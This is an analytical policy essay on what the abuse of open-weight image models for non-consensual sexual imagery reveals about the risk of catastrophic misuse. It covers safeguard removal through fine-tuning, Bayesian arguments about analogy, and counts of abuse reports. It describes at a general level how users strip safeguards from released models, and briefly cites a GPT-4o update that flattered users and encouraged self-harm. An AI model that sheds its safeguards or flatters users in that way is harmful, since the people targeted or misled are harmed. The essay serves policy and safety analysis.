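# What Nudification Tools Can and Cannot Show About Catastrophic Misuse of Open-Weight AI Models

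## Open-weight models, nudification tools and the two lessons drawn from them

Nudification tools are AI models and apps that turn an ordinary picture of a real person into a sexual one. The results are a form of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of a person made or shared without consent. Most of these images come from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. People have made such images on a very large scale since 2022, and writers on AI policy now cite this in a dispute about a much larger danger, that someone will use a released model to kill a great many people. Some conclude that laws against misuse can deal with the harms of released models, while others conclude that safeguards stop working once a model is public.

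### What a release hands over

A model's parameters, or weights, are a list of numbers. In Llama 3 70B, a language model made by Meta, the first four are 0.0005, 0.0005, 0.0004 and 0.0012 (Howard, 2024, *What policy makers need to know about AI*). A short program (under 300 lines for Llama) multiplies the weights by numbers that represent the user's input, adds up the results, and repeats the operation until it has an output. To set the weights, a training program starts with random values, compares the model's output on an example with the output the developer wants, adjusts the weights slightly to bring the two closer, and moves on to the next example. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, puts the cost of this initial training at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars.

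Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data to change what it does, and it takes far less time than the original training. Howard's example is Qwen 2 72B, a Chinese language model whose answers dismissed reports of detention camps in Xinjiang as a lie. Other developers fine-tuned it for about 0.03 percent of the original training time, and the new version's answers stated that the Chinese government had detained an estimated one million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims. Fine-tuning works equally well for removing behavior that the original developer had good reason to train in.

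A safeguard is a measure meant to keep people from using a model for harm. Developers build some safeguards into the model during training, for instance by removing harmful material from the data or teaching the model to refuse certain requests. They place others around the model, such as filters that check what users type and what the model produces. A closed model stays on the developer's servers, so the developer controls all of these safeguards and can also watch for abuse and ban accounts. Releasing the weights gives up most of that control, because anyone with the file can run the model without the filters. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can also undo the safeguards trained into any model, so defenders can only hope to make removing them laborious.

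A developer also cannot take back an open-weight release. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models. Removing a model from one site does not remove the copies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that after Civitai, another sharing site, banned models built to reproduce real people's likenesses, users uploaded more than 5,000 of them again on Hugging Face. Developers also mostly cannot see how people use a model after downloading it. Michigan Public's *These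 AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) explains that these models run on the user's own computer and need no internet connection, so the developer never sees the requests.

### Nudification tools and the size of the harm

Skilled Photoshop users could make sexual fakes before the current generation of AI. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) traces open-source face-swapping models back to 2017 and counts nearly 200 nudifying programs built on such models. These older methods took skill or time, or gave unconvincing results. In August 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator with open weights. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), its training data contained a substantial amount of pornography, and users could switch off the filter that came with it. Early abusers mostly targeted celebrities.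 Within weeks, however, researchers published personalization methods, which fine-tune an image model to reproduce one particular subject, and abusers could then target anyone with a few photographs online. Hobbyists shared ready-made variants, and others wrapped the models in apps that require no technical skill. When the Oxford Internet Institute examined downloadable deepfake variants, it found that 96 percent targeted identifiable women, some of them social media users with small followings. Congress responded with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law on May 19, 2025 (AGORA, *TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025)*, 2025). The tools remain easy to find. For its July 2026 report *Unmoderated by Design*, the nonprofit AI Forensics tested nine image-editing tools on Hugging Face, and seven produced fake nudes without the testers trying to get around a safeguard, according to *Hugging Face AI Models Used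 for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (OECD, 2026).

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of a model that leads to mass death or comparable damage in a single event or campaign. Biological and chemical weapons are the usual examples. NCII is "low-stakes" by comparison only in the sense that each incident injures a limited number of people, and society survives it and can change its laws or technology before the next one. The harm to victims can still be devastating. The Council on Foreign Relations lists depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, self-harm and suicide among the effects. The total harm across many incidents can also be enormous. "Low-stakes" refers to the size of the worst single event, which matters because anyone who plans to learn from mistakes has to survive the first one.

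Public debate often conflates the two kinds of harm. After a demonstration of AI models without guardrails, Representative Andy Ogles warned that people could use them to "manipulate people, destroy lives and build weapons of mass destruction," Michigan Public reported. The arguments below also move from one kind of harm to the other, but in more steps, so readers can see where each argument would need more support.

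### The lesson about law

Ball (2025), writing with a co-author for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a choice at the center of AI policy between regulating models and regulating what people do with them. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, is firmly for regulating uses. In his letter *Regulate AI Applications, Not Technology* he praises two American measures, a ban on fake product reviews and the DEFIANCE Act, a bill imposing civil penalties on people who create and distribute non-consensual deepfake pornography. His reasoning about the bill comes to this:

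1. AI is a general-purpose technology, and a developer who releases a model's weights cannot control what others do with it.
2. Many image generators have guardrails against pornography, but users can often defeat them with cleverly worded requests or, where the weights are open, by fine-tuning.
3. A law can instead punish the harmful application, whatever tool the offender used. The DEFIANCE Act would apply equally to someone who drew the image in Microsoft Paint.
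4. Such a law guards against the harm without stifling the technology.
5. Therefore the two measures are a good model for protecting citizens against "other potentially harmful applications."

Ng does not mention catastrophe. To apply his argument to it, a reader has to assume that mass killing belongs among those other applications and that a law penalizing people for what they have done would work about as well against it, and Ng asserts neither. But his letter comes closer to the question of catastrophic misuse than its examples suggest, because it also criticizes SB 1047 as poorly designed, and that California bill was about very large harms. Howard quotes its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, as saying that developers of the most powerful open models would have to test for "extremely hazardous capabilities" before release.

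The letter also cannot be cited as evidence of whether laws of this kind have reduced NCII. When Ng wrote it, the DEFIANCE Act had passed the Senate but not yet the House, so he was praising the bill's design and had no results to report.

Other writers on this side say more about catastrophic misuse and rely less on nudification. Howard wants legislators to regulate the deployment of AI systems but not the release of weights, because he thinks weights harm nobody until someone builds them into a working system. He applies this argument even to the worst cases, observing that pen and paper can also help design a weapon of mass destruction. He does not use NCII as evidence. A Brookings article does build on the nudification case, but it urges Congress to extend the protections of the TAKE IT DOWN Act to other present-day AI harms.

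Rescorla comes closest to connecting nudification tools with catastrophic misuse. He treats synthetic sexual imagery, weapons of mass destruction and open-weight models as case studies in one document, and concludes each time that restricting the models will not stop determined users and that defenses have to work further downstream. His reason is that controlling the models is impractical, and he does not claim that downstream measures have succeeded. He is fairly pessimistic about NCII, citing research that activity moved elsewhere after a large deepfake site closed. "Downstream" also means different things for images and weapons. For sexual images, he relies mainly on large platforms refusing to make or carry them. For weapons, he wants governments to restrict precursor materials and detect attempts to buy them. These measures aim to stop an attack before anyone dies, which punishing the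 offender afterwards would do little to achieve.

### The lesson about safeguards

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT who works on AI safeguards, starts from much the same facts as Ng. Both hold that a developer cannot control a released model and that fine-tuning can remove its guardrails. They part over what should follow. In a talk of November 30, 2025, published as *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper used sexual deepfakes to persuade an audience of safety researchers that open-weight models deserve more of their attention. The argument runs roughly as follows:

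1. Open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, and their use is growing exponentially.
2. Once released, they spread permanently and nobody can reliably monitor them. Users can trivially disable external safeguards and can undo internal ones with enough work.
3. Serious harm has already followed. People who make child sexual abuse material prefer open models because these run offline, on their own devices, with little chance of moderation or detection.
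4. Therefore anyone who takes AI safety seriously has to take the risks of open-weight models seriously.

Casper's conclusion is modest. He gives no probability of a catastrophe and does not call for an end to open releases. He says their benefits for safety research and for spreading power more widely are hard to overstate. Extending his conclusion to catastrophic misuse requires at least two more assumptions: that safeguards against, say, help with biological weapons would fail as those against pornography did, and that an attacker who got past them would gain something decisive.

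On the first of these, the talk contains contrary evidence. Casper reports a partial success in biology. Developers who removed much of the material on biological hazards from a model's training data made it about ten times more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than earlier methods applied after training had. He calls the result a proof of concept. Still, it suggests that "safeguards fail" is too broad a lesson to apply from one harm to another, since a dangerous capability is harder to bring out in a model that never learned the material than in one that learned it and was then trained to refuse.

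The most explicit use of nudification as a warning dates from 2022, when Casper, Christoffersen and Yew wrote, within months of Stable Diffusion's release, that the case raised concerns about "abuses of more dangerous systems in the future." They emphasized that a restricted model could be imitated. OpenAI had kept the weights of its own image generator, DALL-E 2, private, filtered its training data, screened requests and suspended suspicious users, apparently with success. Less than five months later, the public had a comparable model with almost none of these protections. One reader replied that the technology "ought to be handled through legislation and law enforcement," so both lessons appeared on the same web page in the first months of the dispute.

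More recent uses of the example are more careful. Casper and colleagues (2026) cite AI-generated child abuse imagery as part of a "growing precedent" for people fine-tuning open models to do harm. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* gives the same example of how open weights affect risk. Neither uses it to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. Kamachee and colleagues write that the role of open models in NCII does not imply that such models do more harm than good overall. Casper co-wrote the 2022 post, the 2026 paper and *Video Deepfake Abuse*, so they should not count as independent readings of the evidence.

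### Three questions inside one record

Nobody in this dispute denies that the harm happened. Ng calls the practice disgusting and says it is hurting many people, including underage girls, and Casper calls its effects devastating. Better counts would show how much NCII there is, but they would not by themselves support either lesson.

It is harder to say why this happened. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, found in 2024 that open models generate most of this content. It also noted that the fake images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024, one of the best-known incidents, came from a closed model. Two years later, users of Grok, a closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, made as many as 7,751 sexualized images in an hour, a figure that Kamachee and colleagues cite as proof that closed models with weak controls can also face severe misuse. Misuse also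 varies among open models. A version of Stable Diffusion trained on filtered data attracted far less sexual use than the versions before and after it. The causes may include open weights, the contents of the training data, missing safeguards and slow legal responses, and these can work together. Tech Policy Press points out that the copies already in circulation also make it harder to regulate any single model, so open weights weaken some kinds of law as well as safeguards.

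Even if open weights caused most of the NCII, and however well or badly the law has coped with it, any belief about their role in mass killing would need separate grounds. An image generator produces the harmful picture itself, whereas someone who wants a chemical or biological weapon still needs materials and laboratory skill after the model has answered. Rescorla considers it difficult to tell how much AI adds to that threat.

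## When evidence about one harm bears on another

Evidence supports a hypothesis only if the evidence is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives an example using American deaths in 2000. About 0.87 percent of Americans died that year. Of those who died, 57 percent were 75 or older, compared with 5.6 percent of those who lived, so the likelihood ratio is about 10. Learning that a randomly chosen American was 75 or older therefore multiplies the odds of death (the probability that the person died divided by the probability that they did not) by about 10, and raises the probability of death from 0.87 percent to 8.2 percent.

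The same test applies to the nudification record. In a dangerous world, someone will probably use an open-weight model to kill a great many people within twenty years. In a safer world, this is very unlikely, perhaps because the laboratory work stays too hard for almost everyone who would want to do it. Mass production of fake nudes needs a downloadable image model, training data that includes nudity, and many people who want the pictures, and both worlds have all three. If, for illustration, the record had a 95 percent chance of arising in the dangerous world and a 90 percent chance in the safer one, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.06, and a forecaster who had put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent should move to about 5.3 percent.

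The record can double the odds only if it had at most a 50 percent chance of arising in the safer world. Anyone who thinks the chance was that low should be able to explain what would have kept people in that world from making these images.

Evidence that makes a claim more probable must make its negation less probable, so the record as a whole cannot both raise and lower the chance of catastrophe. The two sides cite different parts of that record. Casper points to the removal of safeguards, and Ng points to the possibility of punishing whoever makes the image. A forecaster has to weigh both.

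Forecasters in 2026 also already know about nudification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the general problem that conditioning on something a person already knows changes none of her probabilities. A forecaster can ask what she would have believed without the nudification record, or check whether her current estimate already includes it. If she made a high estimate partly because safeguards on image models failed, and then raises it after reading about nudification apps, she has counted the same evidence twice.

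### What an analogy needs

The 95 and 90 percent figures above came from a judgment about causes. Philosophers who study analogy have tried to work out when such a judgment is sound.

Counting the resemblances between two cases can lead to absurd conclusions about what else they share. John Stuart Mill thought that every resemblance, unless we know it to be irrelevant, makes it somewhat more probable that the cases are alike in a further way. By this standard, nudification and catastrophic misuse look close, because in both the weights are public, nobody can recall them, the developer cannot see how people use them, and fine-tuning can change what the model does. But the philosopher Peter Achinstein noticed that "has the same color as," applied to swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with," applied to line segments. This resemblance gives us no reason to infer that congruent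 line segments gather in groups because swans of the same color do.

Some resemblances even count against the conclusion. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which is some reason to think that Mars could have supported life. Mars today resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, but the cold makes life less likely. Similarly, many countries punish both nudification and bioterrorism, but punishment makes bioterrorism less likely.

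Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, proposed in 1966 to set out an analogy in two columns, one for the familiar case and one for the case in question. Resemblances run across the columns and causal relations run down them. She required the feature that someone wants to carry across to have a causal relation, within the familiar case, to the resemblances. She also ruled out an analogy once someone had shown an essential difference between the columns. Physicists had modeled heat on the flow of a fluid, for example, and on Hesse's view that analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. (She further required the resemblances to be observable, which would exclude analogies in mathematics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects that condition.)

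Paul Bartha's 2010 account allows more kinds of connection. He asks for a clear link in the familiar case between the known similarities and the predicted one. This link may be causal, statistical, or a mathematical proof. He also asks for some reason to think the same kind of link could hold in the new case, and for no critical difference between the cases that would prevent it.

How useful the analogy with nudification is depends on what someone wants to predict from it. It is a good guide to whether people will strip the safeguards from a released language model, because users of image models could do so once they had the weights, and people who have a language model's weights are in the same position. It is a poor guide to whether mass death will follow. Fake nudes spread once the safeguards were gone because the picture is itself the injury, whereas advice about a weapon does not injure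 anyone by itself.

John Norton, another philosopher of science, doubts that any general rule for analogies exists. He thinks each analogy depends on facts about the particular case, which researchers have to find. If he is right, studying image abuse cannot replace studying weapons.

Analogies can also serve the more modest purpose of showing that an idea deserves investigation. Casper's talk used sexual deepfakes mainly in this way, and the analogy is good enough for that. Some philosophers think analogies can also help confirm hypotheses that nobody can test directly. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Gebharter, who include hypotheses that are untestable for moral reasons, distinguish three types of confirmation by analogy and find that a leading Bayesian model covers two of them. That model came out of work on laboratory systems that imitate black holes. Critics of that work object that nobody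 knows whether the mathematics behind the imitation describes real black holes. A forecaster who uses evidence about nudification to predict terrorism faces a similar objection, because she would first have to show that the same account of misuse fits both.

### From rats to people

Toxicologists face a practical version of this problem whenever they test a substance on animals. Research on aflatoxin, a carcinogen, found that rats were the best available stand-in for humans, although the two species metabolize it in significantly different ways. The philosopher Daniel Steel built much of his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries* around this example. Russo's (2009) review of the book, *Comparative process tracing*, explains what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. To know whether rats are a good guide, a researcher seems to need to know already how the substance acts in people, which would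 make the rat tests unnecessary.

Steel's solution is to work out the mechanism in the rats first, then compare it with the human one only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ. This takes much less knowledge of humans than tracing the whole mechanism would, but it yields a fairly weak conclusion, which gives the direction of the effect but not its size. If aflatoxin causes cancer in rats and has no opposing effects there, then it also causes cancer in humans, provided that at least some humans have the mechanism with nothing blocking it.

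An extrapolation from nudification that met all of Steel's conditions would therefore show only that removing safeguards raises the chance of catastrophe by some amount. Most people in this dispute could accept that and still disagree about whether the amount is large enough to matter.

Even the direction of the effect is less certain than it looks, because open weights may help defenders as well as attackers. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that people often defend open releases by arguing that they let more researchers audit systems and find vulnerabilities. Zhang doubts that this argument will hold in cybersecurity, where an attacker needs to succeed only once and a defender has to protect every point of entry. Still, if open weights help both sides, someone has to estimate the net effect, and evidence about image abuse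 is of little help in doing so.

Russo adds her own objection that different mechanisms can produce the same statistics, so a researcher may know that a cause has an effect without knowing how. This problem already arises in the nudification record, where researchers cannot separate the effect of open weights from that of the training data by counting images.

### Five links

A forecaster has to split catastrophic misuse into stages before comparing mechanisms at the stages where they probably differ. Risk analysts already do this. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) draws on a chain published by Sandberg and Nelson in 2020 that follows a biological attack from design to release. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes splitting misuse into the number of people who might attempt it, the number of attempts each would make, the chance that the sequence of steps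 succeeds, and the damage. Analysts keep dividing the steps until an expert could quantify each one, and they leave out any step that an attacker could skip.

For an open-weight model, five links are enough to show where nudification is informative:

1. Someone wants to kill on a large scale and makes a serious attempt.
2. They obtain a model without working safeguards.
3. The model gives decisive help, meaning help without which they would fail.
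4. They complete the remaining practical steps, and the weapon works.
5. Nobody stops them in time.

The two cases differ a lot at the first link, because a great many people want sexual images of someone they know or have seen online, while hardly anyone tries to start an epidemic. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, assumes that in a given year about 0.3 per million people with a doctorate in laboratory biology would try to make a virus as a weapon, compared with about 0.01 per million people without a science degree. These figures are rough, and Righetti says that experts disagree about them, but counting fake nudes would not make them more accurate.

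The two cases have most in common at the second link, because the same methods remove the safeguards in both. People without technical skill can also use a version that someone else has already altered. The one serious difference is that filtering information about biological hazards out of the training data leaves an attacker less to recover, though this has a parallel in the version of Stable Diffusion trained on filtered data.

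The two harms work differently at the third link. An image model that produces a convincing nude has completed the harmful task. How much a language model helps someone build a weapon depends on the user's expertise, because a trained virologist may need no help and a beginner may need more than any model can give. Zhang complains that safety evaluations routinely leave their assumption about the user's expertise unstated. The best evidence on this link comes from experiments that measure uplift, which is how much having the model increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task.

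For nudification, the fourth link is little more than sending the picture to someone, while for weapons it is most of the work. Zhang lists six attributes that separate capable attackers from incapable ones: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money, and the time they are prepared to spend. A person using a nudification app needs almost none of these. Time alone may exclude most would-be terrorists. Righetti estimates that of the people willing to spend a month on such a project, about a third would continue for three months and 8 percent for a year.

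The fifth link is partly shared, because offline use removes one source of warning for investigators in both cases. But someone who makes a fake nude at home does nothing else that an outsider could notice before the harm occurs. Someone who builds a weapon has to buy materials and work unobserved for months, and the police or a supplier may become suspicious at any point.

### What certainty about one link can do

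The chance of a catastrophe by this route is the product of the probabilities of the links, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier links held. The numbers in the table are invented to show the arithmetic. The forecaster first gives a 0.7 chance that an attacker can get a model without working safeguards, then raises it to 1 because of the nudification record.

| Link | Before | After |
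|---|---|---|
| Someone makes a serious attempt | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| They get a model without working safeguards | 0.7 | 1 |
| The model gives decisive help | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| They complete the remaining steps | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Nobody stops them | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Catastrophe | 0.07 percent | 0.1 percent |

Her estimate has gone up by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. If she had concluded from the record that removal was only 90 percent likely, the factor would have been 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29. Neither factor depends on the values of the other links.

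The factor depends on how likely the forecaster already thought it was that safeguards would be removed. Someone who in early 2022 gave safeguards a 90 percent chance of holding would have had to multiply her estimate by ten. Someone who already thought removal 95 percent likely would raise hers by about a twentieth. So the record may have mattered to some people when Stable Diffusion came out and still be of little use to a forecaster now, after users have spent several years stripping safeguards from one model after another.

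Evidence about safeguards could also lower this estimate more than it could raise it. Learning that they always hold would reduce the estimate to zero, because the chain breaks if any link does, but learning that they always fail would raise it by less than half. Likewise, if legal measures were certain to stop every attacker in time, the other four links would not matter. But a forecaster who lowers her estimate of the chance that nobody stops an attacker from 0.5 to 0.4, based on the response to nudification, should cut her total by only a fifth.

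The links may be connected, so that evidence about one is also evidence about the others. Suppose would-be attackers are more willing to try when they expect to find a model without safeguards, so that the chance of a serious attempt is 0.2 if safeguards come off and 0.05 if they hold. Safeguards come off with probability 0.7, so the overall chance of an attempt is 0.155. A forecaster who multiplies 0.155 by 0.7 and then by the last three links gets 0.054 percent. When she learns that safeguards always come off, she raises her estimate to 0.1 percent. That is 1.84 times her earlier figure, so the limit of 1.43 seems not to hold.

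Her starting figure was wrong. Attempts are more common when safeguards come off, so the chance of both is 0.7 times 0.2, or 0.14. She had multiplied 0.155 by 0.7 and got about 0.109. With the right figure, she would have started at 0.07 percent, and the increase would again have been by a factor of 1.43.

This is true in general. A catastrophe by this route requires that the safeguards be gone, so the catastrophe entails the removal. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, when a hypothesis entails a piece of evidence, learning the evidence divides the probability of the hypothesis by the prior probability of the evidence:

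P(catastrophe, given removal) = P(catastrophe) / P(removal)

This formula holds whether or not the links are independent. A correlation between them can make the update look larger only if the forecaster left it out of her first estimate. That mistake is easy to make. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the chance of a successful attack by multiplying the chances of its steps, but acknowledges that its model cannot be used to calculate how likely one step is given success in another.

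The limit can also fail because the record contains more than the fact of removal and might be direct evidence about the other links. To justify a tenfold increase, the record would have to raise the product of the other four links about sevenfold, in addition to its effect on the second.

Two parts of the nudification record might justify a somewhat larger increase than 1.43, though it is hard to see either one producing a factor of seven. First, many people who would never have learned Photoshop made fake nudes once an app could do it for them, and easy access might likewise draw in people who would not otherwise have considered a weapon. Righetti allows for something of the kind by doubling the assumed rate of attempts among people without doctorates in the scenario with more capable AI. But doubling that rate can at most double the total, and no model has yet made weapons nearly effortless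 to produce, as apps did with fake nudes. Second, governments responded slowly. If that reflects a general inability to keep up with AI, the fifth link looks weaker too. But the agencies that watch for weapons plots are mostly not the ones that failed to take down pictures, and they had been doing that work for decades before these models existed.

Evidence about the third and fourth links could bear on the risk of catastrophic misuse. Righetti's central estimate is that if AI enabled many more science graduates to do the laboratory work, and also helped them plan, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or a very small group would rise almost sevenfold, from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent, without further countermeasures. The uncertainty is very large, with a 90 percent range for the second figure of 0.15 to about 13 percent.

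Such a change would also make the loss of safeguards more dangerous. In the invented example, if better models raised the chance of decisive help from 0.1 to 0.5, certainty that safeguards would be removed would raise the total risk from 0.35 to 0.5 percent. The total still rises by a factor of 1.43, but the added risk is five times what it was. People who worry about safeguards because they expect much more capable models are reasoning soundly, though they can learn very little from the nudification record about when such models will arrive.

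### Choosing a reference class

A forecaster might prefer to skip the links and ask how often similar events have happened before, but she then has to decide which events count as similar. She would put an 80-year-old American man's chance of dying in 2000 at 0.87 percent if she classed him as an American, and at 8.2 percent if she classed him as an American aged 75 or older. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek 2007) argues that versions of it arise for all the main interpretations of probability, including those that don't define probability as a frequency.

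Catastrophic misuse of an open-weight model fits into at least three classes, which suggest different levels of risk. One class is misuse of open models, which also includes fake nudes, child abuse imagery and other misuses of downloaded weights. The risk a forecaster infers from this class depends on what she counts. If she counts incidents, almost none come anywhere near mass death, which is reassuring and supports people who trust the law. If she counts harmful capabilities and asks how often people have abused one after a developer released it, the rate looks high, which is alarming and supports people who worry about safeguards.

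Image abuse is a narrower reference class with a longer history, going back to Photoshop, and it is the right one for forecasting more image abuse. But the absence of mass killings in that history is no reassurance about catastrophic misuse, because none of the images could have killed thousands of people.

Terrorist adoption of new technology is a third class, and the only one of the three involving people who want to kill. Biological attacks are very rare in this class. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that spent an estimated $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, failed several times to make biological agents and turned to sarin gas. But almost all of these cases predate useful AI models, so they show how hard the work was without their help.

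Even careful forecasters have to choose which cases to use for comparison. To estimate how long a would-be bioterrorist would persist, Righetti looked at bomb plots and biological crimes, surveyed experts and forecasters, and checked the results against studies of dieting, New Year's resolutions and gym membership. The case studies suggested that 5 to 45 percent would keep going for a year, while the survey suggested about 5 percent. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* finds that statistical methods can reduce the problem of choosing a comparison for someone making many predictions at once but cannot solve it for an individual case, so they are not much help with a single event of this kind.

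Using a different reference class for each link avoids some of the problem. Misuse of open models is a sensible class for the second link, where the mechanism is the same, and terrorism is a better one for the first, fourth and fifth. The third link has no good class, because until the past few years nobody could get competent help with a weapon from a machine.

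## The argument that law after release keeps harms manageable

Ng's letter praises laws that punish harmful uses of AI and leave the technology alone. To conclude that society can handle catastrophic misuse of open weights in the same way, someone has to defend four premises:

1. Action taken after release has contained nudification.
2. This action came from the law and from intermediaries (companies such as hosting sites and payment processors that stand between a tool and its users), and did not depend on limiting access to weights.
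3. The same kinds of action would work against catastrophic misuse.
4. Governments would have time to learn what works, because AI does its harm in many small incidents.

The first two claims are about the past and can be checked against counts of images and court cases. The other two are predictions about a different kind of harm, so the nudification record can support them only where that harm works the same way as nudification.

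### What the counts show

"Contained" might mean that the harm has fallen, that it has stopped growing, or that it is smaller than it would have been if nobody had acted. Published counts are relevant to the first two meanings, and they suggest that the harm has grown. Kamachee and colleagues report an early count by Graphika, a firm that analyzes online networks. Graphika found that 34 providers of synthetic sexual images drew more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. It also found 52 Telegram groups, with at least a million users, that gave access to such services.

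Most of the newer counts concern AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which overlaps with nudification because much of it shows real children. Two organizations publish the main series. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, where companies and the public in the United States report suspected exploitation. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds abuse imagery online and works to have it removed.

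| Count | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberTipline reports involving generative AI | 4,700 | 67,000 | 1.5 million | – |
| AI abuse videos found by the IWF | – | 13 | 3,440 | – |
| AI abuse images and videos found by the IWF | – | about 7,000 | 8,029 | – |
| British children's reports of faked sexual images of themselves | – | – | 397 | 420 |

IWF's *AI becoming 'child sexual abuse machine'* (2026) gives the video count for 2025 and reports an increase of 26,362 percent, which is so large mostly because analysts had found few videos the year before. IWF's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives the combined count, which was 14 percent higher than in 2024 and implies the 2024 figure of about 7,000. In October 2026 the charity announced that it had found more AI-generated abuse images in the first six months of the year than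 in all of 2025, according to a news item listed in IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*.

None of these figures measures how much abuse took place. Amazon alone sent 1.1 million of the 1.5 million CyberTipline reports for 2025, and NCMEC notes that Amazon's reports contained no actionable information. Another version of the same page, NCMEC's *Generative AI*, gives a 2025 total of more than 400,000. Reports therefore grew about 22-fold in a year if Amazon's are counted, and about sixfold if they are not. Only about 7,000 reports concerned users who had generated or possessed AI abuse material, and about 30,000 more concerned attempts to generate it. Another 12,000 came from companies that had found abuse material in training data.

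Changes in reporting can also affect the totals even when behavior stays the same. CyberTipline reports of all kinds fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because companies could now bundle reports about the same viral content. NCMEC cautioned that the fall did not mean less harm, according to the advocacy group Fight the New Drug.

The IWF's count of videos rose by more than 3,400 in 2025, but its combined count of images and videos rose by only about 1,000. If both counts use the same definitions, the number of still images must have fallen by about a third. Offenders may have switched to video, or analysts may have spent more time looking for it.

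The most important gap in the report counts is private use of open-weight models. Companies report what they detect on their own services, and hotlines find what people publish, so someone who runs a model at home and shares the result with nobody generates no report. The counts could rise because companies had started to look. They could also fall because offenders had moved to their own computers, so a law that only caused that move might look like a success.

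The children's reports come closer to measuring harm, because each one involves a victim. Their rate roughly doubled, from 397 in twelve months to 420 in the next six. But CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that the figures include images edited without AI, and some of the increase may come from more children hearing about the service.

So the first premise currently has little support. The counts give no reason to think that the harm has fallen or stopped growing, although they are too poor to show how fast it is growing. The harm may still be smaller than it would have been without any response, but nobody has a comparison that would show this. Much of the response is also too recent to have had an effect. American platforms have had to remove images on request only since May 19, 2026, six weeks before the latest counts end.

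Society has coped with nudification tools, and a defender of the argument could make this weaker claim instead. But a society can survive this kind of harm without any laws against it, so its survival is not evidence that the laws worked.

### Prosecutions, seizures and unfinished bills

The TAKE IT DOWN Act made it a crime to publish intimate images of a person, real or fake, without their consent. That provision took effect as soon as the president signed the law. The act also gave platforms a year to set up a process for removing such images when the person shown asks (Congressional Research Service, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2025).

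The first conviction under the criminal part of the Take It Down Act shows that the law can lead to a long prison sentence, but that the sentence can come long after the harm begins. In January 2025, police in Ohio charged James Strahler with misdemeanors after he harassed a former girlfriend with real and AI-generated sexual images, and served him with a protection order. By April he had started again. Investigators eventually found several more victims, including other former girlfriends and their mothers, and he pleaded guilty to federal charges in April 2026. In September a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison, as Cole (2026) reported in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*.

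The new law probably accounts for little of that sentence. It allows at most two years for an image of an adult and three for an image of a minor, according to Beck's *Fake Images and Real Victims*. Strahler also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child abuse, which were already crimes. Closing down one tool would also have done little to stop him, because he had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone, according to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*.

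Federal prosecutors had charged three people under the Act by July 2026, by Beck's count. The Justice Department's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* alleges that two of them, men arrested in May, posted thousands of images and videos. One man's page had at least 2.1 million visits. Beck thinks the law is useful against prolific offenders like these but doubts it will prevent isolated cases, in which an ex-boyfriend or classmate makes a few pictures. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) reports that experts warn such cases are getting harder to prosecute.

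Authorities have acted faster against websites. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced that it had seized two sites that published fake sexual images of famous women, after a tip from Italian authorities, and French police arrested a man who allegedly helped run them. In September the Manhattan district attorney announced the seizure of 12 more, which carried the likenesses of 1,200 people (Cole, 2026, *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*). The FBI and French authorities took down another two in October and arrested a suspected administrator (Johnson, 2026, *FBI, French authorities seize deepfake CSAM-for-sale websites*). These operations removed places to publish or sell images, but the models that made the images remained available.

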